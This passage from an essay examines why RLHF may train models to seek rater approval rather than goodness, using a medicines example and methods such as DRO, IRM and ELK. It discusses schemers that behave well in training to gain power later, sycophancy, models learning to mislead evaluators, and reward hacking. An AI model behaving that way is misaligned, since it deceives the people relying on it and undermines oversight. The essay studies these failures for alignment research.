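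*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses other possible targets. A model might aim at reward itself, follow a bundle of habits that worked in training, or be a schemer, which behaves well in training to gain power later. A schemer that recognized all four prompts as training would give the good answer to each, so even correct labels would not rule it out.

### Worst-group training with lay raters and pharmacists

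To use group DRO here, the company would need a group of cases in which goodness and approval lead to different answers, such as questions from users with popular mistaken beliefs. Somebody would also have to label those cases by goodness. If the lay raters label them, the extra weight on this group trains the model to agree with the mistakes more reliably. A coarse group can also hide failures within it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. The model might do well on questions about antibiotics as a whole and still get the ones about colds wrong.

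Another option is to take the worst case over raters instead of over prompts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a version of preference learning that replaces the average preference across annotators with the preference of the least favourable ones. Suppose 90% of the raters are lay people and 10% are pharmacists, and they compare an answer that agrees about antibiotics with one that corrects the user:

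| Answer | Lay raters who prefer it | Pharmacists who prefer it | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 60% | 5% | 54.5% | 5% |
| Corrects the user | 40% | 95% | 45.5% | 40% |

The mistake scores higher on average, but the correction scores higher in the worst case, even though the algorithm has no information about which group is right. This result depends on the lay raters being divided. If 97% of them preferred the agreeable answer, the worst cases would be 5% for agreeing and 3% for correcting, so the mistake would score higher in the worst case too.

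### Rater pools as environments

The company could also treat lay raters and pharmacists as two environments and use IRM to look for a pattern that holds in both. Lay raters often prefer responses that agree with a mistaken user, but pharmacists rarely do, so agreement would correctly fail this test.

Accuracy can also fail IRM's full constraint. If lay raters choose the more accurate answer 70% of the time and pharmacists choose it 95% of the time, accuracy goes with a different average label in each pool. The rule "choose what this rater would approve of" satisfies the constraint if the model can distinguish the two pools, for example because pharmacists write more technical requests. This rule predicts both pools' choices equally well, and it would also work for a third pool whose beliefs the model had learned.

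A mistake that both pools make equally often also passes the test, so IRM would not reject the tidy timetable if the pharmacists didn't know about the interaction either.

### Training reward models to disagree

DivDis and ACE train several hypotheses to give different answers to the same new inputs. It is easy to check whether two classifiers both say "cow", but two assistants rarely write exactly the same text even when they agree. The company could avoid this problem by training several reward models. Each would choose between the same two answers, so it would be easy to see if, for example, one preferred the timetable and another the warning.

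But the reward models might instead differ in how they score length or the use of lists, and then none of them may represent goodness. Both methods also require every hypothesis to fit the training labels, and a reward model that tracks goodness can't fit the labels that the raters got wrong. If the raters are wrong on 2% of comparisons, the company must allow a training error of at least 2%, and many unwanted hypotheses also meet that standard. Causal reward models have the same problem because they learn from the same choices.

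Someone must then choose a reward model. In the CoinRun experiment, a person could tell from two images which one showed the agent getting the coin. In the six-medicines case, a lay judge would see two plausible answers and might well pick the timetable, which would select the reward model that tracks rater approval.

### Why more labels can make it worse

Extra labels average out independent errors, but raters' errors may not be independent. If five raters all believe that antibiotics cure colds, for example, they will all give the same wrong label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can also push raters' judgements in the same direction, and that checking whether raters agree does not remove this kind of bias.

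A model can learn such predictable errors. The compression account of Marty and colleagues gives an idea of when it would, by adding the bits needed to describe a hypothesis to the bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose the raters make predictable errors on 2% of comparisons. A perfect model of the raters needs no corrections. A model of goodness needs

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.141

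bits for each comparison. If the model of the raters takes 10,000 more bits to describe, because it must include their mistaken beliefs, it becomes the cheaper hypothesis after 10,000/0.141, or about 71,000 comparisons. Below that number, the account predicts that training will favour goodness, and above it approval. The figure of 10,000 is invented, but any finite difference gives some number of comparisons at which approval takes over. Random errors wouldn't have this effect, because a model of the raters couldn't predict them either.

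*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking which answer is better mixes quality with agreement. This is plausible if the added comparisons come from the same raters, but too strong as a claim about all comparisons, since having pharmacists label answers that repeat popular mistakes about medicines would separate quality from agreement.

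*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that further training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. In the usual form of this training, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose the model originally agrees with mistaken users half the time, and agreeing earns 0.2 more reward than correcting them. After training, it will agree 55% of the time if β = 1 and 88% of the time if β = 0.1. The paper's remedy is to choose the policy closest to the usual solution that is no more sycophantic than the original model. This prevents an increase but leaves the original sycophancy in place, and it requires a way to recognize sycophantic answers.

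*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the same problem in practice. Training a model on human feedback increased people's approval of its answers but did not necessarily make the answers more correct, and people made more errors when evaluating them. For example, after a model was trained on question answering, evaluators were completely confident in more of its wrong arguments. When the researchers trained with a better reward, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the original reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

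### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains the best-known statement of the argument that a model might learn its evaluators' beliefs instead of the truth. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating complicated machinery. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would also look good.

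To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the fact that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the correct answers only in simple situations that they understand. At least two reporters would fit all of these answers:

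- The direct translator takes the predictor's internal account of what happened and translates it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

If a thief visibly carries off the diamond, both reporters answer "no". If the plan substitutes a perfect fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the training data make a mistake, the human simulator can copy it and get a lower loss than the direct translator. With perfect labels, the two have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would find.

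In the medicines example, the human simulator corresponds to rater approval. If asked whether the six medicines are safe together, it would give the answer a lay rater would believe. The direct translator corresponds less closely to goodness, because a model can report facts honestly and still have bad aims. But if raters could rely on honest answers to factual questions, they could ask whether the medicines interact before choosing between the timetable and the warning, and far fewer harms would stay hidden.

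### What the impossibility theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns ARC's argument into a theorem. It describes training with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows how variables, including the agent's answer and its reward, affect one another. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it directly, so their feedback can't depend on it directly.

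An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, which means that

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every possible answer y′.

Y is the variable the question asks about, y is the agent's answer, o is what the agent observes, and P_A is the probability according to the agent's model of the world. If a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time, he is honest when he repeats the linesman's call, even when the call is wrong.

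An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers looks promising. Their next two results concern an evaluator that rewards whatever it believes to be true:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator believes instead of its own best guess.
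- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Their example for the second result is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. One possible agent always gives the verdict the engineer would give. In training, the engineer's verdict is always right, so this agent gets the highest possible reward, and a strategy that may produce any agent with the highest reward may produce this one. When this agent later sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, it calls the code correct.

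The theorem depends heavily on what Friedl and colleagues mean by "indifferent". They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The result rules out certainty about which agent training will produce, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the simulator. A strong simplicity bias or a suitable form of pretraining could make the honest agent much more likely. Developers could also base their feedback on the agent's internal computations, which a theorem about feedback on behaviour doesn't cover.

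The result about learnable mistakes doesn't assume indifference, but it does assume that the agent is exactly optimal, so one predictable mistake in a million labels is enough to exclude honesty. Real training stops short of the optimum, and ARC expects a method with a bias towards the direct translator to tolerate some small rate of error. The result also assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward, which is a poor description of an agent that places a hospital's orders.

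The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers to one of them. The correctness of code fits this assumption fairly well, but it is less clear that goodness is a single variable that everyone's model of the world shares.

### Better judges for disputed cases

The most direct response is to use better judges. A pharmacist with a database of drug interactions could label the prompt about six medicines correctly, which would rule out approval by lay raters as a hypothesis.

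ARC proposed having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, since the operator knows the trick. But a reporter could still pass by simulating a person who thinks of every trick that people can understand. ARC also proposed having AI assistants teach people new science so that they understand more tricks. But training a predictor may discover facts more efficiently than any process that people can follow. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed people and still miss tampering that relies on facts unknown to them.

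Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can find any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show that assisted raters usually fail. In the medicines example, a pharmacist would help raters catch every interaction in the database, leaving only those that the model has inferred and pharmacologists haven't yet discovered.

Developers can also make mistaken labels less harmful. ARC suggests giving an answer a loss of 1 only if a person considers it clearly worse than an alternative, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Before the person judges, an AI critic can point out how they might be wrong. A rater who learns that viruses cause colds may then decline to judge the answers about antibiotics, so the correct answer gets a loss of 0. Another suggestion is to find the few training examples that most affect the answers in disputed cases, and discard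 them or relabel them more carefully.

### Finding the disputed cases

Better judges are expensive, so a developer needs to know which cases to send them. One way to find these cases is to look for requests on which existing models disagree. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in use to generate more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profitability.

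Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and used the standard deviation of the scores to measure disagreement. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. The differences were much larger on more than 70,000, with some models favouring a value that others opposed.

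Disagreement also helped find problems in a model spec. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. All five violated it on the same request 5 to 13 times more often when disagreement was high. Many of these high-disagreement requests exposed conflicts within the spec, such as one between assuming users have good intentions and restricting dangerous information.

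Finding a disputed case doesn't settle how to label it. Three language models that judged whether answers complied with the spec agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In some of these cases, the developer must decide what the spec should mean before anyone can supply a correct label. The study may also be biased towards Claude, which was the source of the list of values and did most of the scoring. Differences between models may come from pretraining or other training, not only from gaps in specs.

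For the three value targets, the search's main weakness is that it overlooks errors all the models share. If all twelve models missed the interaction between two medicines, they would write similar timetables, and the search would not select that request. The search is better suited to finding conflicts between values that people already recognize.

### Does pretraining favour goodness?

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that the processes that make large models competent also give them strong tendencies towards behaviour that fits human norms. On the compression account, a model that already has a concept of goodness needs few extra bits to adopt it as a target. The 71,000 comparisons in the earlier calculation would rise if goodness's advantage over approval grew. Model spec midtraining is meant to create such an advantage.

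But pretraining also teaches models what people believe and like. ARC makes this point about the human simulator, noting that if the predictor already models people well, the reporter can reuse its model of human judgement. So approval may also need few extra bits. The feature-strength results don't show which of the two targets a model adopts more easily, because they measure how easily a classifier picks up a cue such as sycophancy.

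The kind of character that post-training selects matters too. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* notes that guidelines usually ask raters to judge single answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, rather than choose what a wise and honest character would say. A rater may prefer the more agreeable answer each time, even if they would rather have an adviser who tells them hard truths. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* warns that rewards could select a character that displays virtue without caring about what is good. Such a character could give the good answer to all four prompts in the table while somebody was checking, so a head start for good-sounding answers is weaker evidence than it seems.

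### Acting while the target is uncertain

If nobody can tell which target is right, the model could take several into account. Stuart Armstrong, one of the developers of ACE, calls his version of this idea value extrapolation. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. The data fit the goal of making people happy, R₁, and the goal of making videos of happy people, R₂. Armstrong wants the AI to work out both goals, then either ask which one people meant or pursue a cautious mixture such as

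log R₁ + log R₂.

The logarithms penalize a plan that neglects either goal. If one plan scores 1 on R₁ and 100 on R₂, and another scores 10 and 40, the first has the higher average (50.5 against 25), but the second has the higher sum of logarithms (6.0 against 4.6). Summing logarithms improves on the average that the "prudent" agent used in CoinRun, but it works only if the rewards are positive and the intended goal is one of the candidates. Armstrong also accepts that some concepts, such as liberty, may have no single correct extension to situations unlike any in the past.

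A more general form of caution is to ask for help or do nothing when the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty table and now finds a vase there. Its training data are consistent with rewards under which breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it should ask before moving the vase or do nothing risky until help arrives.

The robot first has to notice that something is different. In tests on CoinRun and a maze, sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs failed to identify when the agent pursued the wrong goal. It worked better to have the agent simply ask for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it. Language-model agents can benefit from just being told that they can quit, and should do so unless they can rule out negative consequences. This instruction raised their safety by 0.4 points on a 0-to-3 scale and lowered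 their helpfulness by only 0.03.

Disagreement among raters can also serve as the warning sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an agent's reward in proportion to the disagreement among three simulated annotators. One scores deceptive traps accurately, one consistently finds them moderately appealing, and one scores them erratically, so the differences between their scores expose the traps. But if all three found a trap equally appealing, as the lay raters find the timetable for six medicines, there would be no disagreement to lower the agent's reward.
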